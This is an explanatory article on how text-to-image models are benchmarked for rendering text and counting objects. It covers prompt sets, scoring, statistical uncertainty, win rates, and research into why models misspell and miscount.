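# Testing whether text-to-image models can spell and count: prompt sets, scoring and win rates

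## What the tests measure and how one is put together

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro, and the openly downloadable FLUX and Stable Diffusion families. These models produce convincing photographs, paintings and diagrams, but they sometimes misspell requested words or draw four apples when the prompt says six. Researchers therefore test text rendering, which means drawing the requested words legibly and with the right spelling, separately from counting, which means drawing exactly as many objects as the prompt specifies.

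Spelling and counting are easier to measure than most of what an image model does. People who disagree about whether a picture of a bakery is beautiful will rarely disagree about whether its sign reads FRESH BREAD. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), a test covering 27 kinds of image error, calls the human score for counting and text "entirely unambiguous". That holds for a shop sign or a handful of loaves, but it is a little strong for crowded pictures. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) found that people who count the same picture agree less as the number of objects grows.

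### The parts of a model

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the parts that most current models share. The prompt goes first to a text encoder, a language model that converts it into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Imagen, the Google model presented in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), used an off-the-shelf language model with 4.6 billion parameters as its text encoder. The rest of Imagen received the prompt only as these vectors, so if they lacked some detail about a word's spelling, it could only make up for that with what it had learned from the captioned pictures in its training data.

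The next part is the image autoencoder. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, which is a lot to generate directly. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and one that turns such a grid back into pixels. A common design shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so the model only has to fill a 64 × 64 grid. Heavy compression saves computing time but can lose fine detail, such as the strokes of small letters. Some models don't use an autoencoder. Imagen, for example, generated an image of 64 × 64 pixels, and two further models enlarged it to 1024 × 1024.

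The generator draws the picture. A diffusion generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, steered by the text vectors, until a picture remains. An autoregressive generator produces the image as a sequence of codes, predicting each from the ones before, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. Hybrids use an autoregressive model to plan the picture and a diffusion model to render it. Diffusion models usually have a setting called the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Saharia and colleagues found that raising it improves the match to the prompt but makes the image look worse, so testers who use different guidance weights are in effect testing different models.

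The last element is the random seed, a number that determines the starting noise or the random choices along the way. With the same prompt, settings, seed and software, a model will normally draw the same picture again. With a new seed it draws a different one, which may have the right spelling even if the first did not. A test therefore has to estimate how often the model gets a prompt right.

### How images go wrong

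The table shows the usual failures on small invented examples.

| Failure | Requested | Drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled text | FRESH BREAD | FRESH BRAED |
| Missing text | FRESH BREAD | FRESH |
| Duplicated text | FRESH BREAD | FRESH BREAD BREAD |
| Malformed text | FRESH BREAD | the right letters, but the R has an extra leg |
| Misplaced text | FRESH BREAD on the sign | FRESH BREAD on the baker's apron |
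| Too few objects | three loaves | two loaves |
| Too many objects | three loaves | five loaves |
| Merged objects | three loaves | one loaf, and two that run into each other |
| Wrong split | three loaves and two rolls | two loaves and three rolls |

Text-to-image models often misspelled, dropped and repeated words in 2022, when Liu, Garrette and colleagues studied these errors in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*. Most of the Imagen samples they show contain a misspelling or a misshapen letter, such as a mangled "ff" in "coffee". The strongest models now handle short signs well but make errors in longer texts. In *TextCanvasBench*, Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models a short prompt for a travel illustration, and all five pictures were equally coherent. They then expanded the prompt into a full travel guide with four destinations, paragraphs and a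 footer. The openly downloadable models left text out, garbled it and lost the layout, while the commercial models kept more of the text and layout intact.

A model can avoid one type of failure and still make another. On the same test, with Chinese prompts, Qwen-Image scored about 86 out of 100 for well-formed lettering but 41 for reproducing the complete text, because words were wrong or missing. Misplaced text is harder to catch, because every character can be correct. In one chart, Boogu-Image drew the requested figures 2.0% and 0.5% correctly but attached them to inflation instead of GDP growth.

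The usual measure of a spelling error is edit distance, the smallest number of character changes that turn the drawn text into the target string (the exact text requested). FRESH BRAED, FRESH BRE and FRESH BREADED are all two changes away from FRESH BREAD, though the first swaps two letters, the second omits two and the third adds two. This is a reason to record the type of error as well as its size. *WeGenBench* (2026) makes the same criticism of edit distance in general, and *TextAlign* (2026) sorts errors into missing text, wrong words and defective characters.

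For counting, Wadhwa and colleagues describe a prompt for 51 raccoons that often yields far fewer, with some animals missing and others fused together. They also saw models default to a habitual number of objects regardless of the number requested. When a prompt names two kinds of object, models can mix up the categories. For a standard example, "Three cats and one dog sitting on the grass", a model might draw two cats and two dogs, which matches the total but not the count of each animal. Under the usual rule, which *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) follows, an image passes only if both counts are correct.

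### The steps of a test

Every test of this kind follows much the same order, starting with the choice of one skill. Hayes and colleagues give the example of "Six oval stones", a prompt that an image can fail because there are five stones or because the stones are round. A single score doesn't show which, so a counting test should leave out "oval".

The next step is to write the prompt set, a fixed list of descriptions that goes to every model under test. Simple templates help because they hold everything constant except what is being tested. Liu and colleagues put each of 500 words into the same sentence about a sign. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) fills a template with a number, an object, a scene and a style to produce prompts such as "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style."

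Fixing settings such as image size, guidance weight, the number of denoising steps and the seeds can decide the result. *Draw and Tell* (2026), which trains image models to describe their own pictures, gives two scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one widely used prompt set, each from a different paper. The second score is 2.4 points higher on texture and 7.2 points lower on placing objects in the plane. The new training method improved the placement score by 7.0 points, its largest gain. The two measurements of the same model therefore differed by slightly more than the improvement, so only a rerun of both versions under identical conditions could reveal it.

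Commercial services often hide their settings and change without notice, so testers have to use the defaults and record the date. Wadhwa and colleagues collected their OpenAI images in January and February 2025, when ChatGPT generated images with DALL-E 3, so their OpenAI score doesn't apply to GPT-Image-2.

Next, each model generates several images per prompt, using a different seed for each. Four images is common, but *Draw and Tell* uses ten and *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* uses twelve. Testers should not pick the best image afterwards unless the test explicitly measures the best of several attempts.

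A person or a program then scores every image. The program may be optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text in an image, an object detector, which finds each loaf and draws a box around it, or a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in text. The scorer needs the rules beforehand. For instance, Liu and colleagues ignored capitalization because real signs often use all capitals.

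A model's overall score depends on the mix of prompts in the test. Across the five models that Hayes and colleagues tested, 52% of images were right when the text was three tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 13.6% were right at ten tokens. A prompt set with equal numbers of each length would give an overall score of 33%, while one with four short prompts for every long one would give 44% for the same models. Reporting results separately for each text length, or for each requested number of objects, avoids this problem.

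The last step is to state the uncertainty. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent images right, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true rate lies within about two standard errors in 95% of cases. In the short-text category of *FineGRAIN*, FLUX scored 64% (16 of 25 images) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 48% (12 of 25). The standard error for FLUX is √(0.64 × 0.36/25), or 9.6 points, so its true rate could be from about 45% to 83%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 the range is about 28% to 68%. A difference of four images is too small to establish which model spells better. Over all 27 categories, with roughly 750 images per model, FLUX led by 51.0% to 40.1% with standard errors of 1.8 points each, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain.

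The formula assumes independent images, but images from the same prompt are not independent, because a hard word is hard under every seed. The usual remedy is a bootstrap over prompts. The tester draws prompts at random from the set, with repetition allowed, keeps all the images from each drawn prompt together, and recomputes the score. After thousands of repetitions, the tester reports the range of the middle 95% of the recomputed scores as the interval.

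### Accuracy and preference

These tests produce two kinds of results, direct accuracy and win rates. Direct accuracy is the share of images that match their prompts, with each image judged on its own. A win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons that a model wins. In each comparison, a rater looks at two models' images for the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Many leaderboards convert these results into Elo scores, ratings in which the gap between two models predicts how often one will beat the other.

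Suppose two models are given the prompt "a bakery sign reading FRESH BREAD with three loaves below". Model A draws an attractive, detailed shopfront with three loaves, but the sign reads FRESH BRAED. Model B draws a flat, dull picture of three loaves under a sign that reads FRESH BREAD. On direct accuracy, both models pass for counting, but only B passes for text. Ten raters then choose the image they like better. Seven choose A, two choose B and one calls a tie. A's win rate is 70%, or 75% if a tie counts as half a win, so A comes out ahead despite its spelling error.

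How strongly raters prefer one model can depend on the question they are asked. In tests on DrawBench, the prompt set that Saharia and colleagues published with Imagen, raters compared sets of images from Imagen and DALL-E 2. They said which set was of higher quality and which better represented the caption. Raters preferred Imagen on quality in all 11 categories of prompt, but clearly preferred it on fit to the caption in only 7.

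Features unrelated to the prompt can also sway a vote. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that people tend to rate images with more attractive faces as better, even when those images match the prompt no better or match it worse, and that this distorts leaderboard rankings. Asking raters only how well an image matches its caption reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a single vote still covers the spelling, the loaves and everything else in the description.

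A win rate is also relative, so a model can rank first even when every model fails. All five models in *FineGRAIN* scored zero on the prompts for counts of multiple objects, but a side-by-side comparison of the same images would still have produced a ranking. Direct accuracy has the opposite weakness. Once the leading models are right nearly every time, the test is saturated and no longer separates them, though raters may still have a firm preference. Which number matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to print a sign, for example, needs the text to be correct. Wu and colleagues note that some companies building models for professional design are shifting from win rates towards an absolute pass rate, the share of images that are satisfactory on their own.

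### From DrawBench to dedicated benchmarks

Early tests covered text and counting as small parts of a general evaluation. DrawBench, from 2022, had about 200 prompts in 11 categories, including colours, rare words and deliberately misspelled requests. Its "Counting" category held 19 prompts with numbers from one to five, and its "Text" category had prompts such as "A storefront with 'Deep Learning' written on it." For each category, 25 raters compared sets of eight images from two models. The results showed that people preferred Imagen, but not how often Imagen drew five cars when the prompt said five. Later that year, Petsiuk, Siemenn and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark*, had twenty graduate students grade images from 1 to 5 at three levels of difficulty. On counting, DALL-E 2 earned 92% of the possible marks for one to three objects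 and 54% on the hardest prompts, most of which involved ten objects or more.

Dedicated benchmarks followed quickly. Liu and colleagues released DrawText in 2022, with 500 spelling prompts and 175 more that a graphic designer helped to write. *NumBench*, which tests counting, now has 640,000 prompts for up to 100 objects. *TextCanvasBench* has only 1,600 samples, but half of them require at least 240 characters and the longest requires 8,423. Much of this growth happened because models were nearing the maximum score on earlier tests. On the Chinese half of LongText-Bench, a 2025 test with texts of a few dozen words or characters, GLM-Image and GPT-Image-2 score almost the same, at 0.979 and 0.983 out of 1. On the Chinese prompts of *TextCanvasBench*, which also scores layout and meaning, they score 0.73 and 0.91.

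## Why image models misspell and miscount

A misspelling can start in any part of a text-to-image model. The text encoder may not hold the word's spelling, the autoencoder may blur its strokes, and the generator may draw well-formed letters in the wrong order. Training captions also matter, because a model learns to connect written words with drawn ones only from images whose captions include the words shown. Counting errors have about as many possible sources. Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing only one part of a model. Others are still guesses, though some are plausible.

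### How tokens hide the letters

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer usually cuts it into tokens and replaces each with an ID number, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each ID. A common word such as "bread" usually has a single ID, so the model's input doesn't show that it has five letters or that the second is an R. Rarer words get several IDs, one for each piece. Liu and colleagues call text encoders that work this way character-blind. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2, Imagen and the other leading image models of 2022 all used one.

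"Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering" measured spelling with WikiSpell, a text-only test in which the model receives a word and has to return it with spaces between the letters. Among the most common 1% of English words, T5-XXL, the language model that supplied Imagen's text encoder, spelled only 66% correctly. For that result the encoder was frozen and only T5's decoder was trained, so the score shows how much spelling information the encoder's vectors carry. Training the whole model raised accuracy on rare words from 65% to 90%, but on the common words only from 66% to 68%. Rare words consist of pieces that turn up in other words, so practice on some helps with the rest, but a common word is usually a single token, and practice on other words gives no information about its spelling.

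One remedy is an encoder that takes characters as input. ByT5, a relative of T5, receives text as bytes, and in English each letter is one byte. Even its 300-million-parameter version spelled 97% of the common words correctly with the encoder frozen. Making the model larger also works, up to a point. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that doesn't take characters as input, spelled over 99% of the English words correctly but only 63% of the Thai ones. Its English score may be so high because the web contains pronunciation guides, typos and words spelled out letter by letter.

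Liu and colleagues trained several image models on the same captioned images for the same number of steps, changing only the text encoder. The ByT5 models beat the T5 models by at least 25 percentage points on the most common words and at least 30 on the rarest. In 11% of their samples for 23 irregular verbs, the T5 models made errors such as drawing "fighted" for "fought", which are hard to explain unless the letters were missing from the input. The ByT5 models never did this. For at least 10% of the most common words, the T5 models got all four images wrong, so trying a new seed may not help when the encoder lacks the spelling.

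Character input makes images match their descriptions less well. On DrawBench prompts, most of which don't ask for text, raters judged that T5-XXL matched the description better on 60% of prompts. The ByT5 models, which use character input, were more likely to leave out an object or use its usual colour instead of the requested one. Joining a small ByT5 to T5-XXL closed most of that gap and kept the better spelling, while making the encoder only 4.8% larger. The models also differ in training, since ByT5 was trained on over 100 languages and about 70 times less English. That should have hurt its English spelling, which makes its spelling advantage more convincing.

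Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Glyph-ByT5* that an encoder also needs to represent what letters look like. They rendered up to a million pictures of text in about 300 fonts and trained ByT5 so that its vectors for a string were close to an image model's vectors for the picture of that string. They used near misses such as "Hdppy" for "Happy" as wrong answers. They then attached different encoders to SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model, and measured the share of words it drew correctly with each.

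| Encoder added to SDXL | Up to 20 characters | 100 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| T5-Large | 48.5% | 26.1% |
| ByT5-Small | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| ByT5-Small trained on letter shapes | 92.6% | 83.2% |

Replacing T5 with ByT5 added 12 points on short texts and 16 on long ones, even though ByT5-Small is the smaller encoder. Training on letter shapes added another 32 and 41 points. The test used design images such as posters, and the training images also took their fonts, colours and layouts from design images, so the gains may be smaller on photographs of streets.

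Missing letters in the input are therefore a tested cause of misspelling, but not the only one. The ByT5 models still occasionally dropped, repeated and merged letters, and Liu and colleagues attribute those errors to the part of the model that draws the image.

### How the autoencoder loses strokes

Small print has strokes one or two pixels wide. The autoencoders of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 turn each block of 8 × 8 pixels, which holds 192 colour values, into 16 numbers. A letter eight pixels high fits in roughly one such block, so those 16 numbers have to encode the letter's shape as well as its colour and background.

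In *TextInVision*, Fallah, Patel and colleagues tested the autoencoder on its own, without a prompt or a generator. They collected 1,000 pictures containing text, including advertisements, web pages, book covers, posters and billboards, all at least 640 pixels wide. They encoded and decoded each picture with an autoencoder, then compared what OCR software read in the original and in the copy. Word retention, the share of words that came through exactly, was 39% for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder, 42% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 51% for FLUX. The average edit distance between the two readings was 127, 122 and 107 letters, respectively.

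Word retention is a strict measure because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as lost. The *TextInVision* supplement pairs it with partial accuracy, which is one minus the total edit distance divided by the total number of letters. If a sign says FRESH BREAD DAILY and the copy reads FRESH BREAO DAILY, two of three words are intact, so word retention is 67%, while partial accuracy is 1 − 1/15, or 93%.

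The retention figures probably overstate the loss. OCR makes mistakes too, and any difference between the two readings counts as loss from the autoencoder. The pictures also included web pages and other material with small print. *TokBench* (2025), which tested many autoencoders on text and faces, found the worst losses at small sizes, so a large shop sign is much less likely to be damaged than the terms and conditions at the bottom of a poster.

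Fallah and colleagues call the autoencoder a bottleneck. The generator learns from grids of numbers that the encoder made, so it has little opportunity to learn grids that decode into sharper letters than any encoded photograph, although it could in principle produce them.

Better training can recover some of the loss. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team retrained only the decoder of an existing autoencoder, using documents, slides, posters and synthetic paragraphs. The autoencoder's pixel accuracy on pictures of text rose from 26.8 to 36.6 decibels, reducing the squared error to about a tenth of its previous value. Because the encoder hadn't changed, the compressed grid must already have contained the detail that the old decoder failed to restore.

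Pixel accuracy is a poor guide to legibility because closing the small gap in an "e" so that it looks like an "o" changes very few pixels. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) criticizes the usual measures for this and scores its autoencoders by OCR on about 3,000 document pages.

The problem keeps coming back because stronger compression saves so much computation. Going from a compression factor of 8 to a factor of 16 leaves a quarter as many grid cells, and the generator's computation grows with the square of that number, so it falls to about a sixteenth. To preserve the strokes in their newer work, the Qwen team stored more numbers in each cell, using 64 for each 16 × 16 block, which brings the ratio back to 12 to 1, the same as in FLUX. They also added a shortcut that carries pixel information past the early compression steps, and they trained on synthetic characters between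 5 and 20 pixels in size. They rendered this text over ordinary images because models trained on plain black text on white did badly on real pictures with text over a busy background.

Autoregressive generators often have a harder version of this problem, because their autoencoders replace each cell with an entry from a fixed dictionary. *InsightTok* (2026), which tries to improve text and faces in such systems, measures compression in bits per pixel, which is the number of codes times the base-2 logarithm of the dictionary size, divided by the number of pixels. A 512 × 512 image stored as 1,024 codes from a dictionary of 16,384 entries uses 1,024 × 14 bits, or about 0.055 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed colour image. In *VTBench* (2025), the autoencoders of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which don't use a dictionary, preserved fine detail better on every measure than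 the dictionary systems, many of which blurred lines and broke up shapes.

### Captions that leave out the words

An image model could make up for a weak encoder by learning from captioned pictures what each whole word looks like. Liu and colleagues considered this inefficient because the model has to learn each token separately and only from pictures that show it.

Spelling also depends on the captions. In a random sample of 100 images from Laion-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, about 71% contained text and around 60% showed some match between the caption and the visible words. A photo of a shopfront captioned "our trip to Lisbon" trains the model to draw lettering without indicating which letters to draw. Cropping can cause a similar problem, because the caption may mention words that have been cut off. Imagen's spelling improved when Liu and colleagues trained it further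 on uncropped pictures, though the 380,000 extra training steps may account for part of the gain.

The Qwen team used a vision-language model to write new captions and told it to copy any visible text, untranslated, in quotation marks. They also made training pictures from known text, including paragraphs on plain backgrounds, words on paper or wooden boards inside photographs, and slide templates with the wording replaced. These synthetic pictures made up only about 5% of the data. Their main use is for rare characters, since many Chinese characters hardly ever appear in photographs.

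Qwen-Image was one of the better models of 2025 at rendering long text, especially in Chinese. But the team changed the captions, synthetic data, training order and autoencoder all at once, so its success doesn't show how much each change contributed. Incomplete captions are a likely cause of misspelling, though these experiments didn't isolate their effect.

### Why long strings are harder

Long texts are harder partly because each additional letter is another chance for an error. If a model drew each letter correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a 10-letter string right about 90% of the time and a 100-letter string about 37% of the time.

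To spell a word, an image generator has to coordinate its letters. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that diffusion models often draw clear individual symbols in meaningless combinations. They suspected that the network denoises each symbol mostly by using the noise in that symbol's own region of the image. To test this, they measured how strongly the network's output for one symbol responds to small changes at each point of the noisy input. Their local dependency ratio is the sum of the squared responses to points inside the symbol's region, divided by the sum over the whole image. At a ratio of 1, the network draws the symbol with no influence from its neighbours.

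In one experiment, every training picture showed four handwritten digits in a square, with the top two adding up to the same total as the bottom two, such as 2 + 9 and 7 + 4. The training data left out 200 of the 670 such combinations. A standard diffusion network called a UNet soon drew good digits, but only 20.6% of its pictures satisfied the sum rule, and its ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. A transformer, which can relate any part of a picture to any other, reached about 90% by reproducing combinations from its training set. Its ratio fell at about the time its accuracy rose. Fewer than 0.5% of the pictures from either network showed a valid combination that was not in the training data.

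They saw the same stages when they trained on 1,000 common English words. The pictures were fuzzy at first, then showed clear letters in nonsense order, and finally copied the training words. They also proved that, in a simple two-layer network, early training pushes the ratio towards 1 when every pair of symbols is statistically independent.

These small networks had no prompt specifying which word to draw, so the result applies most directly to the gibberish that fills book spines and distant signs in generated pictures. When a prompt supplies the words, the text encoder can give the generator information about what belongs where. Lu and colleagues measured a high ratio in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as these models drew text, but they didn't lower it to see whether spelling improved. Local denoising is a plausible cause of misspelling in large models, supported by some measurements.

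In *TextInVision*, Fallah and colleagues found that errors grew with the length of a word, but models did better with two words totalling 16 letters than with one word of 16. Models also did better on gibberish than on long, rare words. The paper's explanation is that models recognise a rare word as meaningful and then fail to produce it, whereas they don't treat gibberish as meaningful. Another possible explanation is that a tokenizer has to break gibberish into very short pieces, sometimes single letters, which gives the encoder something close to the spelling.

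### What training pictures teach about number

"Geese" is an adequate caption for a picture of fourteen geese, and few people count them, so the word "fourteen" rarely appears beside a picture of exactly fourteen things. Most photographs also show only a few countable objects. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes natural images as heavily biased towards counts of one to five.

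A model trained on such data may learn what a bowl of apples usually looks like much better than it learns what "nine" means. This would explain the habitual numbers of objects that Wadhwa and colleagues saw in *NumBench*. The text encoder may also contribute to miscounting. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* points to CLIP, the encoder in early Stable Diffusion models, which is known to be weak on numbers. However, Imagen and DALL·E 3 also miscount, even though they used language models instead of CLIP.

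If poor captions were the main cause, good captions should fix the problem. To test this, Zhao and colleagues cut out line drawings of 250 kinds of object and pasted copies at random places on a grey background, so they knew the exact number in every picture. Each count from 1 to 50 appeared equally often. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, which have 2.5, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on between 1,000 and 500,000 of these pictures. Then they asked the models for 1 to 50 rabbits, an animal not in the training pictures, and counted the results with a program that was right on 99.78% of such images.

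Exact-count accuracy stayed below 23% in every case. Training on 1,000 pictures cut FLUX's average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, but with 500,000 pictures the error was still 4.5. The larger Stable Diffusion model did slightly worse with 500,000 pictures than with 1,000.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't solve counting and that the bottleneck is the diffusion architecture. Their experiment doesn't establish the second claim, because they only adapted existing models by training a small set of added weights. Training ran for at most 10,000 steps of 64 images each, enough to go through the largest training set little more than once. A model trained from scratch on accurate counts might do better. The experiment does show that clean captions and balanced numbers are not enough to correct a finished model.

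### When objects merge

When an image model draws two apples in almost the same place, they become one apple. Wadhwa and colleagues built a simple model of this merging, which they call a collision model.

Suppose a prompt asks for *n* objects, and the picture has *M* regions, each with room for one object at the size the generator draws it. Each object lands in a region at random, independently of the others. If two land in the same region, they merge and the viewer sees one.

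The chance that a single object misses a given region is 1 − 1/*M*, so the chance that all *n* miss it is (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ. The expected number of occupied regions is therefore *M*[1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ], and the expected shortfall is *n* minus this number.

A quicker approximation of the shortfall is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*M*), because there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of objects and each pair shares a region with probability 1/*M*. This overestimates slightly when the picture is crowded, because three objects in one region form three pairs but add only two to the shortfall.

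The chance that no objects merge is the product of (1 − *i*/*M*) for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, since each new object must fall in a region that isn't already taken. With *M* = 100, this gives the following results.

| Objects requested | Expected shortfall | Quick approximation | Chance that all stay separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 20 | 1.79 | 1.90 | 13% |
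| 50 | 10.5 | 12.25 | less than one in a million |

The number of missing objects grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs of objects, so asking for 20 objects instead of 10 roughly quadruples the number missing.

Real generators don't place objects blindly, so the model includes a coordination parameter λ, the probability that an object is deliberately placed in a free region. Otherwise it lands in a random region. Let *q* = 1 − λ. If *R* of the *M* regions are already occupied, the next object is lost with probability *qR*/*M*, so the expected number of occupied regions after *n* objects is (*M*/*q*)[1 − (1 − *q*/*M*)ⁿ]. With *M* = 100 and a request for twenty objects, an average of about 0.9 objects are lost when λ = 0.5, compared with 1.8 when λ = 0. None are lost when λ = 1.

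If this explanation is right, a regular layout should help. In *NumBench*, prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 out of 1 on average, against 0.31 for prompts that described a scene layout and 0.32 for those that asked for a random one. The result fits the explanation, but grids may also lead to larger objects and plainer backgrounds, which are easier for the scoring software to count. Wadhwa and colleagues consider the result consistent with collisions but do not claim that it proves them.

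The merging model can't explain pictures with too many objects, because merging only removes them. It also leaves out objects of the wrong kind and a generator's preference for familiar numbers. No one has measured *M* for a real generator. At *M* = 100, the formula predicts that a request for thirteen objects will produce the right number in about 44% of images, so at least one of four images would be correct about 90% of the time. But in T2ICountBench, the test in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, nearly every generator scored below 10% on 11 to 15 objects, even though one correct image out of four counted as a success. Either the pictures had far fewer than 100 usable places, or merging was a minor part of the problem.

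### The starting noise

Zhao and colleagues examined another possible cause, the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. They took a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on 5,000 of their pasted pictures and ran each of 100 fixed noise patterns with 3,000 prompts, producing 300,000 images. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, about half the images from a given pattern clustered around counts specific to that pattern, whatever number the prompt requested. The objects also appeared in nearly the same positions from one prompt to the next, and changing the prompt mostly changed what the model drew there.

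This is only a correlation, so they also chose a box for each requested object, altered the noise inside the boxes, and trained and tested FLUX with the altered noise. The best method reduced the noise inside each box to a tenth of its strength. It raised exact-count accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3% overall, and from 3.8% to 75.0% for requests for more than 30 objects. By comparison, prompts that listed every object separately, as object 1, object 2 and so on, reached only 25.8%.

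The noise effect was smaller on realistic scenes with two to six objects, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 86.3%. The ordinary model already did fairly well on these scenes, so it had less room to improve.

The boxes give the model the number of places, so the experiment doesn't teach FLUX to count. But it is the strongest evidence about where the failure occurs, because it changed only one thing and accuracy more than quadrupled. FLUX can draw one object in each place when the places are already fixed, but it is bad at turning the word "thirty" into thirty places. The collision model describes much the same weakness, with λ measuring how well the places are planned.

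### Rewriting the prompt

A user might try to supply the plan in words. T2ICountBench tests this on 15 models by rewriting requests in four ways. Twelve watermelons might become "3 times 4 watermelons" or a sum of smaller groups. The other versions ask for a grid or describe the positions of the objects.

All four prompt variations made counting worse on average. Plain prompts succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 34% for grids, 26% for multiplication, 23% for addition and 20% for position descriptions. Adobe's Firefly 3 fell from 42% to 10% with multiplication. A few combinations of model and prompt improved slightly, such as DALL·E 3 with multiplication, which rose from 36% to 38%. Each figure for a single model rests on about 90 prompts, so a two-point change could easily be due to chance. The drop for grids is more reliable, as 14 of the 15 models did worse with them.

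This does not contradict *NumBench*, where grids did best, because *NumBench* compared grid prompts with other layout instructions and left the plain prompts out of its published comparison. Together, the two results suggest that a grid is the least harmful layout to request in words, but that a plain request is usually better still. Extra numbers in a prompt may also cause miscounts. For example, "3 times 4 watermelons" contains the numbers 3 and 4 but not the intended total, 12.

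### What newer designs changed

Some newer systems address the spelling problem through glyph conditioning, which gives the generator the drawn shapes of the letters, called glyphs. GlyphControl and AnyText, both from 2023, work this way. Others, such as TextDiffuser-2, use a language model to lay out the text before the image model draws it. Fallah and colleagues found that GlyphControl and AnyText often failed to produce long texts, so supplying the shapes doesn't remove the difficulty of arranging many of them.

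Qwen-Image instead uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters as its text encoder. In WikiSpell, the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM correctly spelled between 62% and 84% of English words, depending on how common they were, so an encoder of this size probably can't spell every word. Qwen-Image nevertheless draws whole paragraphs, which casts some doubt on how much missing letter information still matters. Either newer encoders of that size spell better than PaLM did, or the generator can learn spellings its encoder lacks from a large supply of well-captioned pictures. The token explanation is now most convincing for models with small encoders and for unusual names that appear in few training pictures.

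Developers can also use reward training, in which they generate several images for a prompt, score them automatically and adjust the model to favour the better ones. The scorer can be an object counter or OCR software that checks spelling. In the Qwen team's tests, reward training raised Qwen-Image's counting score on GenEval, a common test of prompt following, from 0.89 to 0.93. GenEval only tests counts up to four, though. Zhao and colleagues tested other models with up to ten objects and had people count the objects in each picture. The table shows how often the models drew exactly the number requested.

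| Model | 4 objects | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 71.3% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 12.5% |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | 76.3% | 57.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, reward-trained | 95.0% | 43.8% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| SimpleAR, autoregressive, reward-trained | 5.0% | 3.8% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

Of the four models, the reward-trained Stable Diffusion model was the best at drawing four objects but was nearly useless at seven. Reward training seems to have taught it to draw particular small numbers of objects without teaching it to count. FLUX did much better with nine objects than with eight, perhaps because nine objects make a three-by-three square. That would fit the idea that these models draw familiar layouts and get the number right when the layout happens to have that many objects.

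SimpleAR's low scores show that replacing diffusion with autoregressive generation is not enough by itself to fix these errors. SimpleAR has only 1.5 billion parameters, though, so its scores are weak evidence about larger autoregressive models. The FLUX noise experiments don't carry over directly to autoregressive models, which don't start from a noise image. Hybrid systems could in principle supply the missing layout in their planning stage, so the noise explanation gives a reason to expect them to do better, but it still needs to be tested on them.

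Image models still struggled with large counts in 2026. Wadhwa and colleagues tested the open model FLUX.2 [dev] and several commercial systems, collecting images from the latter up to July of that year, although their OpenAI images were much older. Every system was weak above 50 objects. Small print also remains difficult enough that *InsightTok* and the second Qwen autoencoder, both from May 2026, were designed largely to preserve it.

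## Writing prompts for a text-rendering test

Each cause of misspelling should make a different kind of prompt difficult. Rare words should fail most often if the text encoder lacks spelling information, small print if the autoencoder loses strokes, and long strings if the generator coordinates letters badly. A tester can separate these effects only by varying one factor at a time. The factors to control are the length of the target string, the number of separate pieces of text, the kind of words, the language, the scene, the layout, and how the prompt marks the words to draw.

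### How much text, in how many places

Accuracy falls so sharply as the text gets longer that a score from prompts with one length of text applies only to that length. A better set covers several fixed lengths, with the same number of prompts at each.

A picture's size limits how long the text can usefully be. The longest prompt in *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of dense text, contains 5,230 characters, and GPT-Image-2 drew it in a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture. Even if text filled the whole picture, each character would get only about 200 pixels, a square about 14 pixels wide. At that size an error may come from the autoencoder or from lack of room, so a test of spelling alone should keep the letters large.

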